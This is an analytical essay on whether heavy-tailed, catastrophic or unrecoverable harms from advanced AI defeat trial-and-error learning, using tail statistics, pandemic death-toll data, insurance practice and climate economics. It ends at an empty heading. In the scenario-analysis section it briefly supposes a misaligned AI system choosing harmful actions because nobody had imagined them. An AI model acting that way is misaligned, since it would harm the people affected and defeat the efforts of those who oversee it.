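# Heavy-tailed, catastrophic and unrecoverable harms from advanced AI: which of them defeat trial and error

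## Three properties of harm and what trial and error requires

Societies usually learn to live with a new technology by trial and error. People adopt it, see what harm it does, and correct their practices and rules. Whether this can work for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the kind of harm its errors cause, and doubters tend to cite one of three properties. The losses may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but still common enough for a few of them to make up most of the total. The harm may be catastrophic, meaning that a single event causes a very large loss. Or the harm may be unrecoverable, meaning that the affected society never regains its ability to act, learn and correct its course.

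Two cases from the twentieth century show that a harm can have some of these properties without the others. In the summer of 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed after market movements that at least two of its partners called a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. The former options trader Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calculates that a movement this large would occur about once in 10^23 draws if market movements followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, but once in 203 under a heavy-tailed alternative of the same scale. The heavy-tailed explanation is far more believable. The loss finished the fund, but the markets went on trading and everyone else could learn from the collapse. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, as the philosopher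 Bostrom (2002) recounts in *Existential Risks*. That risk had only two possible outcomes, so it was not heavy-tailed, but if the atmosphere had burned, nobody would have survived to learn from it.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) sorts risks into two columns, one with thin tails and localized, recoverable harm, the other with fat tails and irreversible, systemic ruin. A shock that spreads through a connected world can have all of the second column's features at once, but these features can also occur separately. For example, the paper lists the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a gamble with two outcomes, as thin-tailed, yet one of those outcomes could be irreversible ruin.

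### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

Suppose accidents of some type keep happening, and let X be the loss from the next one. The survival function, written P(X > x), is the probability that this loss exceeds a given amount x. It falls as x grows, and it falls more slowly for heavy tails than for thin ones.

Taleb illustrates a heavy tail with wealth. In his example, 1 person in 250 owns more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 more than $4 million, 1 in 4,000 more than $8 million, and 1 in 16,000 more than $16 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the proportion by four, no matter how high the threshold is. Under a normal distribution, by contrast, the chance of exceeding three standard deviations is 0.00135 and the chance of exceeding six is about one in a billion. That doubling divides the probability by more than a million, and the next divides it by far more.

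The simplest formula with the constant-ratio property is the Pareto distribution, which the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) defines through its survival function:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for every x at or above m

Here m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α. In the wealth example that divisor is 4, so α is 2. A smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 1, doubling x only halves the probability. Real losses seldom follow the formula all the way down to m, but a distribution still has a Pareto tail if its survival function shrinks like x^(−α) once x is large.

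The exponent also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million and α = 1, and we sort losses into bands of $1 million to $2 million, $2 million to $4 million, and so on. Losses in each band are twice as large as in the band below and half as likely, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, about $0.69 million. There are infinitely many bands, so the mean is infinite. At α = 2, losses in each band are still twice as large but only a quarter as likely. The bands then add $1 million, $0.5 million, $0.25 million, and so on, and the mean is $2 million.

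Variance, the usual measure of spread, depends on squared losses. Doubling a loss quadruples its square, so the variance is infinite at α = 2 for the same reason that the mean is infinite at α = 1. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) states that the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite when α is above 1 and up to 2, and both are finite when α is above 2.

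Losses can have an infinite mean even though every individual loss is finite. The average of the recorded losses is also finite, but it never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is big enough to drag it upwards. A cap on the loss that one event can cause makes the mean finite, even if the cap is enormous. In 2020, Cirillo and Taleb found that the sizes of pandemics have an infinite mean, but this result describes data they had transformed to remove the upper limit set by the world's population.

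Taleb offers a quicker test for heavy tails that doesn't use exponents. If the heights of two randomly chosen people add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. When harms are heavy-tailed, most of a large total likewise usually comes from a single event.

Usage varies between fields, which makes it easy to misread a paper. Some authors report ξ, which is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) notes that the probability density falls with exponent α + 1, one more than the survival function's. The same paper counts any distribution that decays more slowly than an exponential as heavy-tailed, which includes the lognormal, whose mean and variance are both finite. Taleb avoids the term "heavy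 tails" and uses "fat tails" only for power laws and distributions close to them. It is safest to treat "heavy" and "fat" as synonyms and look for the value of α.

A single accident can be large or small, and its victims may or may not recover, but it can't be heavy-tailed. That term describes the distribution of all the accidents that might have happened in its place.

### Catastrophic, irreversible, unrecoverable

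Calling a harm catastrophic, in the sense of size, requires a threshold, and the thresholds in AI policy differ a good deal. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 uses nearly the same figures. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In money, then, two documents from one company differ by a factor of hundreds. (The larger figure comes from the April 2025 version. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting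 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

None of these thresholds refers to recovery. The *Preparedness Framework* covers something close to it in a separate criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", which a risk must also meet before the company tracks it most closely. Because of the "or", a disaster that people feel at once meets the criterion even if they can later rebuild everything it destroyed.

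Whether a harm is unrecoverable depends on what happens afterwards. Taleb and colleagues use the word "ruin" for the possibility of unrecoverable loss, and give the example of a gambler who loses an entire fortune and cannot return to the game. The biological equivalent is extinction. Probability theorists speak of an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave, so no further trials take place. A loss is unrecoverable if it exceeds recovery capacity, the most that a society or institution can lose and still repair itself and change its rules. That capacity varies with who suffers the loss, what reserves they have, and whether anyone outside can help.

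"Irreversible" is a weaker word. It describes a change that nobody can undo, and almost every serious accident causes one. In late 1984 a pesticide chemical leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) reports that the leak killed several thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand. The deaths were irreversible, but India and the chemical industry survived and could still change how plants store and handle such chemicals. Societies can learn from fatal accidents, so irreversibility alone does not prevent learning. Similarly, a company that posts an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot call back the copies, but it can decide differently about the next model.

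An irreversible change can become unrecoverable when it removes something that recovery depends on. Morone and Woodhouse mention polluted aquifers that take centuries to regenerate, and the extinction of a species crucial to a major food chain. Whether a society could recover from such an irreversible loss depends on what alternatives it has.

Some technical papers use "catastrophe" for harms of any size. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies the word to any irreparable harm, and its examples include serious medical errors, a crashed robotic vehicle and discriminatory sentencing. Most of these are small in scale. The paper's claim that trial-and-error algorithms work only if one assumes catastrophe is impossible is therefore about irreparable mistakes, and it is not evidence about a repairable loss of a billion dollars.

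### Whose harm

Whether a harm is recoverable depends on who suffers it, so any judgement of recoverability needs to specify the victim, whether a person, a firm, a country or humanity. Long-Term Capital Management did not recover from the crisis of 1998, but the financial system did.

Bostrom classifies risks on a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly the risk would affect each member of the group, and can be endurable or terminal. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but the victims can recover or find ways of coping. A terminal risk either annihilates them or permanently cripples them in ways that greatly reduce their chance of living the kind of life they aspire to. Death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison are terminal for a person, and genocide is terminal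 for a people. Bostrom classes even major global recessions and moderate global warming as global but endurable, and reserves the term "existential risk" for risks that are both global and terminal.

One event can occupy several cells of the grid. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be endurable for humanity, on Bostrom's account, but terminal for the groups it persecuted. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, but it might be terminal for the cities hit.

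"Terminal" is close to "unrecoverable", but Bostrom's class depends on the life that the victims aspire to, so it could include a civilization that stays permanently far below its potential but can still learn by trial and error. The grid also doesn't represent the shape of a tail. Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension, but that is one number for each adverse outcome, whereas a tail exponent describes how probability changes with the size of the outcome.

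### The eight combinations

Once we specify the victim and a size threshold, the three properties give eight possible combinations. The table uses SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

| Tail of the distribution | Catastrophic? | Unrecoverable? | Example | Victim | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | No | No | A fatal fall from a ladder | Country | Such deaths do not spread, so yearly totals stay steady |
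| Heavy | No | No | An Ebola outbreak that kills two people | Country | A small draw from a distribution that also holds epidemics |
| Thin | Yes | No | The crash of a full airliner | Country | The number of seats limits most of the loss |
| Heavy | Yes | No | The financial crash of 2008 | World economy | One shock cascaded through linked firms |
| Thin | Yes | Yes | Ignition of the atmosphere, as feared in 1945 | Humanity | Two outcomes only; physically impossible, as it turned out |
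| Heavy | Yes | Yes | An engineered pandemic that ends civilization | Humanity | Has never happened; the tail is an inference from natural pandemics |
| Thin | No | Yes | The same fall from a ladder | The person who fell | Hard to fill for humanity |
| Heavy | No | Yes | A market loss of a few million dollars that bankrupts a small trading firm | The firm | Hard to fill for humanity |

The ladder appears twice because the two entries consider the same fall for different victims. Examples for the last two rows are easy to find when the victim is a person or a small firm, whose recovery capacity is far below $1 billion. There are almost no examples for humanity, since a single event that ended humanity's ability to correct itself could hardly be small. A loss that arrives in many steps, none of them large, might fit. Bostrom uses the term "whimper" for something similar, in which a civilization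 drifts gradually but irrevocably towards losing the things people now value. This drift need not involve a heavy tail or a catastrophic event at any point.

The rows with humanity as the victim are also less certain than the others. We can't estimate a distribution for igniting the atmosphere, because there is no record of past attempts. Bostrom says this risk existed in the subjective sense, because physicists could not at first rule it out given what they then knew. "Thin-tailed" in that row means only that the possible outcomes were no harm and total harm, with nothing in between.

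### What trial and error needs

Morone and Woodhouse studied how American regulators handled five technological risks. They break trial and error into five steps: establish a policy, observe its effects, correct for the undesired ones, observe the new outcome, and correct again. For this to work well, they say, the effects of errors must be bearably mild, and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly promptly. Each of these two conditions contains two requirements, so it is clearer to count four.

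Trial and error first requires that someone survive the error and still be able to act on it. Unrecoverable harm threatens this requirement if its victims include everyone who might have learned from the error. When one firm fails, its competitors can learn from the failure, but humanity has no competitors to learn from its failure, which is why Bostrom holds that existential risks rule out trial and error. A smaller catastrophic loss threatens survival only if it exceeds the society's capacity to recover, and whether it will is hard to know beforehand.

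People must also notice the error and trace it to its cause. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. Tracing can fail even when the data arrive on time. Morone and Woodhouse imagine a police department that puts more officers in the subways and then sees crime fall. The cause may be the new tactic, a better economy or a change in the weather. Tracing is also harder when there are many possible causes. American industry used more than sixty thousand chemicals when they wrote, and toxicologists had adequately tested only about two thousand to see whether they cause cancer. Heavy tails might make this requirement harder to meet, because people can learn little from a long record of small losses about the rare ones that make up most of the total. But slow or unclear feedback is not one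 of the three properties, and it can undermine trial and error even where the tail is thin, no single event is large and everyone could recover.

People then have to change their practice before the next trial. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, managing a technology's risks requires enough knowledge to choose a response and enough legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out, and the two are in tension. While a technology is new, rules are easier to set but few people understand the harm; by the time the harm is plain, many people may depend on the technology. Irreversible changes can also limit correction, even when society recovers from them. A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can correct only its next release, while the first trial continues wherever someone holds a copy. A catastrophic loss might also hinder correction if it damages the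 regulators, courts or companies that would have made the change. Sometimes there is no time to finish one trial before starting the next. In the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, decision makers could not test one method of enriching uranium before trying another, so they pursued several at once and adjusted as results came in.

The last requirement is that the lessons be worth the harm done in learning them. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably met this requirement. It was a financial disaster for the utility that owned the plant, but the average radiation dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they receive from natural sources in a year. The accident led regulators to revise operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures. Catastrophic harm threatens this requirement most directly, since thousands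 of people may die for a single lesson. Heavy tails might threaten it too, because the expected harm from one more trial could depend almost wholly on its rarest outcomes. If the harm has no cap and α is 1 or below, that expected harm is infinite.

Trial and error also depends on how much people can learn from an error, and they do not always learn much from a big accident. Morone and Woodhouse consider whether to melt down a large reactor on purpose, somewhere remote, to learn from it. The contamination might be widespread and long-lasting, but they do not think this alone rules out the test. Their main objection is that a meltdown can follow many courses and one test would reveal only a few of them, so even several deliberate meltdowns would probably leave the question of reactor safety open.

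## The view that heavy tails defeat learning from experience

Trial and error usually depends on people using the harm a technology has done so far to estimate the harm it will do next. When losses are heavy-tailed, that estimate tends to be too low, because the rare events that account for much of the average loss have usually not happened yet. Taleb has argued this about financial markets, wars and pandemics, and other scholars have since made related arguments about AI.

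### Why the average arrives late

By the law of large numbers, the average of a growing record approaches the true mean, provided that the mean is finite and the losses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. But the law doesn't specify how many losses this takes. Suppose accidents follow a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $1 million and α = 1.1. The true mean is then $11 million. Half of it comes from losses above $1.024 billion, and only 1 accident in 2,048 is that large. A record of 72 accidents has about a 3.5 percent chance of containing one. Across all the records that lack one, the average loss is about $5.5 million, half the true mean, and nothing in those records shows that the largest losses are missing. At α = 3, about one accident in three is among the largest losses that supply half the mean, so a few dozen accidents give a fair estimate.

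More data makes an estimate of the average loss more accurate, but only slowly when losses are heavy-tailed. Taleb measures the speed with a number κ (kappa), which is 0 for a normal distribution and reaches 1 where the mean no longer exists. The typical error of an average over n losses shrinks roughly like n^(1/(2−κ) − 1). For a normal distribution this is n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as much data. For a power law with tail exponent α between 1 and 2, κ approaches 2 − α as the record grows. At α = 1.1 the error then shrinks like n^(−1/11), and halving it takes 2,048 times as much data.

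A simple check for this problem is the maximum-to-sum ratio, which divides the largest loss in a record by the total of all the losses:

R_n = max(X₁, …, X_n) / (X₁ + … + X_n)

If the mean loss is finite, R_n, the largest loss divided by the total, falls towards zero as the record grows. Among 72 adults, for example, the tallest supplies less than 2 percent of the combined height. If the mean is infinite, losses that make up a large share of the total keep occurring, and the ratio never settles at zero. The same calculation with squared losses tests whether the variance is finite. These results hold for endlessly long records, however. In a short record, a ratio that stays high may be falling very slowly or may never settle at zero.

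### The record of 72 pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied these ideas to 72 epidemics and pandemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. Each is estimated to have killed more than 1,000 people. Where death toll estimates differ, they used the average, but they report the same conclusions for the low and high estimates and for tolls scaled up to today's population.

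The 72 epidemics in the list have a mean toll of 4.9 million deaths and a median of 76,000. The Black Death alone killed 137.5 million people, 39 percent of the total, and together with the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu it accounts for 74 percent. When the Black Death entered the record as the eleventh event, the maximum-to-sum ratio (the largest toll divided by the total so far) was 0.65. After 61 more epidemics and nearly seven centuries, it was still 0.39. Cirillo and Taleb take this slow decline as a hint that the mean is infinite.

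They then estimated the tail directly by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, to the 25 or so events with more than about 200,000 deaths. Before fitting it, they removed the limit set by world population. They estimated ξ at 1.62, which is an α of about 0.62, well inside the range where an uncapped mean is infinite.

The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a conventional 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. The corresponding values of α run from roughly 1.7 down to 0.4, and at some of them the mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show a finite mean, but they add that the variance would still be infinite and the sample average still unreliable.

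Ancient death tolls are also uncertain, so they made 10,000 copies of the data in which every toll could vary by up to 20 percent. ξ stayed above 1 in all of them, and also when they repeatedly deleted between one and seven events at random. These checks address errors in the records, but they can't show that a power law was the right curve to fit, since every copy went through the same fit.

The list itself includes a case where the record understated the risk. It enters COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the average estimate in April 2020, but the disease went on to kill millions.

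### The log-normal alternative

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 tolls and found that a power law is not needed to describe them. A log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the toll follows a normal distribution), restricted to tolls of at least 1,000, fits the whole data set well and has a finite mean.

Corral also drew 72 artificial tolls from the fitted log-normal and arranged them in the same rank order as the historical tolls, with the largest in the Black Death's place. The maximum-to-sum ratio behaved almost exactly as it does in the historical data, even though it must eventually fall to zero for a log-normal, which has a finite mean. So 72 events are too few for the test to distinguish an infinite mean from a finite one when the ratio falls this slowly.

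For the 21 epidemics that killed more than 350,000 people, Corral found no significant advantage for the log-normal over the power law. The log-normal fits significantly better once smaller epidemics are included. The estimate of α also keeps rising as the cutoff rises, whereas it should level off if the tail is a true power law. A defender of the power law can answer that only the largest events matter for the tail, and that Cirillo and Taleb fitted only those, but two dozen events are too few to show whether the tail follows a power law.

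This dispute matters less for trial and error than one might expect. Corral's fitted values imply a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the record. More than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist, but the mean of the rest is still about 11 million. So even if the log-normal is correct and the mean is finite, the average over some 2,500 years of records is probably less than half the true mean.

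### Why AI losses might be heavy-tailed

The legal scholar Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, applies this argument to AI. "Black swan" is Taleb's term for a high-impact event that people fail to foresee but easily explain afterwards. Kolt argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared in AI models without warning and that new harms may do the same, so past incidents are a poor guide. Lawmakers also tend to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Some losses would be impossible to compensate, such as those from a war set off by an attack on AI systems controlling aviation.

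Part of this argument does not depend on the shape of the tail. Taleb attributes black swans to incomplete knowledge and says that heavy tails only make them worse. An analyst could know the tail exponent α exactly and still have no idea what the next disaster will be. But there are specific reasons to suspect that AI losses are heavy-tailed.

**Shared faults.** Many applications use the same general-purpose model, so one defect can appear in all of them at once. Kolt compares this to a 2017 breach in which a single flaw in a widely used software framework exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and researchers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers may be able to absorb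 a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers at once (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026).

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the total loss stays near $10 million a year and almost never exceeds $30 million. If all the firms use one model and fail together, the expected yearly loss is still $10 million, but on average there is no loss in 99 years out of 100 and a $1 billion loss in the other. Someone who watched these firms for thirty years would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no loss.

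*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar result about attacks. In its model, profit-seeking attackers cause losses up to some limit, but with a small probability p, an attacker who wants to do harm strikes the shared system and causes a larger, fixed loss. The worst fraction p of cases then consists entirely of such strikes, so if p is 1 percent, even a complete record of ordinary attacks contains no information about the size of the worst 1 percent of losses.

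Experience is misleading in both examples, but neither has a power-law tail. The shared failure is catastrophic but has only one possible size, whereas a heavy tail requires failures that vary in size across many scales.

**Spreading shocks.** Failures that cause further failures could produce that variation, since some chains of failures would stop early and others would spread far, like epidemics. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) may also act alike without contact. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on overlapping data could converge on the same strategies. People can amplify a shock too. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage leads insurers to withdraw cover, deepens an economic slowdown and erases several trillion dollars of output.

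Not every model of interdependence produces a heavy tail, though. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), several firms depend on one software service, and they can all lose income if a single agent disrupts it. If the expected number of such disruptions is 0.1, the chance of a common loss is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 percent. If the expected number grows tenfold, the chance rises to 63 percent. But the proportional loss in the model is the same whether one disruption occurs or several, so more misbehaviour makes a common loss more likely but does not increase the proportion lost.

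Damage might also jump once a system passes a critical point. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with a control parameter, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Below a critical value, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one. In the paper's working example, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value.

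If the loss grows with the square of the jump, which is one of the options Perrier mentions, the square and the square root cancel and the loss is proportional to the overshoot. The loss then has the same kind of tail as the overshoot, whether that is a power law or an exponential. Perrier notes that several kinds of tail are possible and then works with a generalized Pareto distribution. The threshold explains why a small change could do sudden damage, but the heavy tail is an assumption about the control parameter.

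Almost all of this comes from models. The data consist mainly of market shares and a short history of incidents, and none of these works estimates α from AI losses. Trout and colleagues see signs of thickening tails in the growing severity of the worst incidents, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. This is weak evidence about the tail, because the largest loss is usually bigger when there are more incidents, even if the distribution never changes. Companies' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, and more use brings more incidents. At α = 1, doubling the number of incidents doubles the typical record loss.

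Researchers sometimes borrow data from related fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its scenarios for AI-agent losses with 10,037 public cyber incidents and finds that nearly all fit at least one of its loss categories. This supports the categories, but the paper states that it does not estimate how often real AI agents will cause claims. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, responds sensibly to gaps like this one by allowing tail figures only where a defensible loss distribution exists and calling for stress scenarios otherwise.

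### Scenarios for events that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce such scenarios systematically. It divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on history count only the observed ones. Following Taleb, the paper calls this the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen.

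In their procedure, one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates the catastrophe's likelihood and cost. An agency combines these estimates with those for observed events, publishes the result and commissions another story. Each round moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one.

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise it asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta, with a stated wind speed and direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The detail made it possible to price an attack unlike anything that had ever happened there.

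A simple example shows how much scenario work can improve an estimate of expected losses. Suppose underwriters give an imagined disaster a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and a cost of $40 billion, which adds $200 million a year to expected losses. An analyst who does no scenario work might still have a 1 in 4 chance of thinking of it, so that analyst's estimate would be, on average, $150 million a year too low. Separating the writers from the underwriters also matters, because it lets the underwriters give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability.

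This method addresses missing events better than it addresses heavy tails. The formal model of Carpenter and colleagues multiplies frequency by average severity, so it needs a finite mean, and its formulas for uncertainty also need a finite variance. An uncapped power law with α of 2 or below violates at least one of these conditions. The model also assumes that underwriters' errors average out to zero, and nobody can check this for a disaster that has not occurred. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real disasters may come in clusters, that writers may favour familiar or dramatic stories, and that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions because nobody had imagined them. Some events will remain unimagined however many rounds people run.

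### Estimating a risk and correcting after a loss

If AI losses have an α below 1, people cannot learn the average loss from the record, and they may badly underestimate the danger when they decide whether to deploy a system or how much to spend on safeguards. But they may still be able to correct their practice after something goes wrong. To fix a fault, they need to know its cause and how to prevent it, and a good investigation of a single accident can establish both, whatever the value of α.

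In terrorism insurance, institutions changed their practice after a loss whose risk they had not been able to estimate. Insurers' records contained little warning of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The market for terrorism cover then collapsed, and Trout and colleagues recount that this froze construction and grounded aviation. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created the programme that the Atlanta exercise belongs to.

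The main proponents of the view still recommend ways to learn about these risks. Cirillo and Taleb write that extreme events carry most of the information about a heavy-tailed risk, and they recommend the branch of statistics that studies extremes, which the Dutch have used to decide how high to build their dykes. Kolt wants regulators to give more weight to worst cases when they compare costs and benefits, but also wants them to experiment. For example, to test a safeguard without waiting for a catastrophe, a regulator could pay people to find flaws in high-risk AI systems, vary the rewards at random, and plant some flaws to see whether anyone catches them.

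A more serious difficulty is telling whether a correction worked. Suppose a disaster strikes once in fifty years on average and a reform halves the rate. The chance of a decade with no disaster is 82 percent without the reform and 90 percent with it, so ten years with no disaster are almost no evidence that the reform worked. Engineers can test a repaired part directly, but there may be no comparable test for a law or a safety culture. However, this difficulty comes from rarity, so it also applies to thin-tailed risks when disasters are rare.

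Corrections can also go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and conclude that insurers' statistical models will always lag behind the technology. A fix for last year's failure may do little to prevent failures that only newer systems can cause. The heavy tail is not the main cause of this problem either, since changing technology would make old records less reliable even if every loss were small.

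A heavy tail makes experience a slow and misleading source of estimates and can leave people badly underprepared, but it does not by itself stop them from learning after a loss. By the pandemic study's figures, the Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, and the survivors and their descendants faced the 61 later epidemics in the list. No such list could include an epidemic that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. With α at 0.62, doubling the number of events roughly triples the typical record loss. If losses had no upper limit, continued trials would eventually produce one that exceeded any fixed capacity to recover.

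## What a finite cap on losses changes

Every real loss has a limit. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, and a lender cannot lose more on a loan than the borrower owes. Such a cap makes the average loss finite, but with the heaviest tails the average then depends mostly on the size of the cap, which past losses rarely show. The cap's effect on trial and error depends on whether it is higher or lower than recovery capacity.

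### One tail, three caps

Suppose accidents follow a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $1 million and α = 0.5, and that no accident can cost more than a cap H. Any accident that would have cost more costs exactly H. If we measure losses in millions of dollars, the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/√x for every x from 1 up to H. The mean loss is the area under this curve, plus 1 because every accident costs at least $1 million:

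mean = 1 + ∫₁ᴴ x^(−1/2) dx = 2√H − 1

Without a cap, there is no finite mean, because the mean grows with √H and H has no limit. With a cap of $10 billion (H = 10,000), the mean is $199 million. It rises to about $2 billion with a cap of $1 trillion, and to about $20 billion with a cap of $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy.

The chance that an accident reaches the cap is 1/√H, which is 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent for these three caps. Raising the cap a hundredfold makes accidents at the cap ten times rarer but a hundred times costlier, so the mean loss rises about tenfold. Accidents at the cap account for about half of the mean in each case. The median loss is $4 million under all three caps.

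The cap matters much less when the tail is lighter:

| Tail exponent α | Mean with a $10 billion cap | Mean with a $1 trillion cap | Mean with a $100 trillion cap | Mean with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $199 million | $2.0 billion | $20 billion | Infinite |
| 1 | $10.2 million | $14.8 million | $19.4 million | Infinite |
| 1.1 | $7.0 million | $8.5 million | $9.4 million | $11 million |
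| 2 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

At α = 2, the mean loss is 2 − 1/H, where H is the cap and both are in millions of dollars. A cap of $10 billion lowers the mean by $100 and a cap of $1 trillion lowers it by $1, so we can estimate the mean without knowing the cap. At α = 1.1, a $10 billion cap lowers the mean by more than a third.

An analyst may be unable to tell from a record of accidents which cap applies. Suppose α is 0.5, the record covers 100 accidents, and the cap could be either $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Under either cap, the chance that none of the 100 accidents reached $1 trillion is 90 percent. A record with no loss that large therefore fits both caps equally well, yet the mean loss is ten times larger under the higher cap.

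*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates the effect on policy with a building code. A town that plans for the worst earthquake in a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. If it plans for rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance may hardly change, or it may grow to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres without ever settling. Nordhaus calls the second pattern strong tail dominance. Tail dominance is weak if the distance settles, but only after very rare earthquakes have had a large effect on it. In the Pareto example with α = 0.5, the mean shows strong tail dominance without a cap on losses and weak tail dominance with one.

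### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument that a risk can have strong tail dominance comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) shows that uncertainty about the spread of a thin-tailed distribution is enough to give it a heavy tail. He calls this result the dismal theorem.

The model sets consumption today at 1 and compares it with C, consumption about two centuries from now after subtracting climate damage. Let y = ln C. At y = 0 consumption has not changed, at y = −1 it has fallen by 63 percent, and at y = −5 by more than 99 percent. Suppose y follows a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation s, the scale parameter, which determines how widely outcomes spread.

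The tail would be thin if people knew s. Because they don't, they have to average over its possible values, and most of the probability in the tail comes from the largest ones. For example, s might have a 99 percent chance of being 1 and a 1 percent chance of being 3. The chance that y ends up at least 5 below its mean is about 1 in 3.5 million if s is 1, and about 1 in 21 if s is 3. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is about 1 in 2,100, which is more than 1,600 times the chance if s were known to be 1.

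Weitzman allows s to take any positive value and initially gives each value a weight proportional to s^(−k). People then learn about s from n observations, which make large values of s less plausible but never rule them out. Averaging over s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose density for large falls shrinks as a power law, |y|^−(n+k). More observations make the tail steeper, but it stays heavy for any finite n.

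The theorem also needs an assumption about how people value consumption. Marginal utility is the extra well-being that one more unit of consumption brings, and a standard formula sets it at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. A common value for η is 2. Someone whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level would then value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do today. In terms of y, marginal utility is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls. To find its expected value, we multiply it by the density f(y) and add up over all outcomes:

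E[C^(−η)] = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

With a normal distribution, the density falls faster than marginal utility grows, so the result is finite. With a power law, marginal utility eventually grows faster than the density falls. Suppose η = 2 and the density shrinks like |y|^(−10). Going from y = −20 to y = −21 multiplies marginal utility by 7.4 and the density by only 0.61, so the worse outcome contributes more to the total than the milder one. The same is true of every later step, so the total is infinite.

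The expected marginal utility of future consumption largely determines how much people should give up today to add one guaranteed unit to that consumption. If this expected marginal utility is infinite, almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

The dismal theorem doesn't require α to be 1 or less, because its power law applies to y, the logarithm of consumption. Even a very steep power law gives an infinite result. But the theorem requires that consumption can fall without limit. If the density shrinks like |y|^(−100), marginal utility starts to grow faster than the density shrinks only around y = −50, where consumption is about 2 × 10^(−22) of today's level, too low for any society to exist.

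### Replies to the theorem

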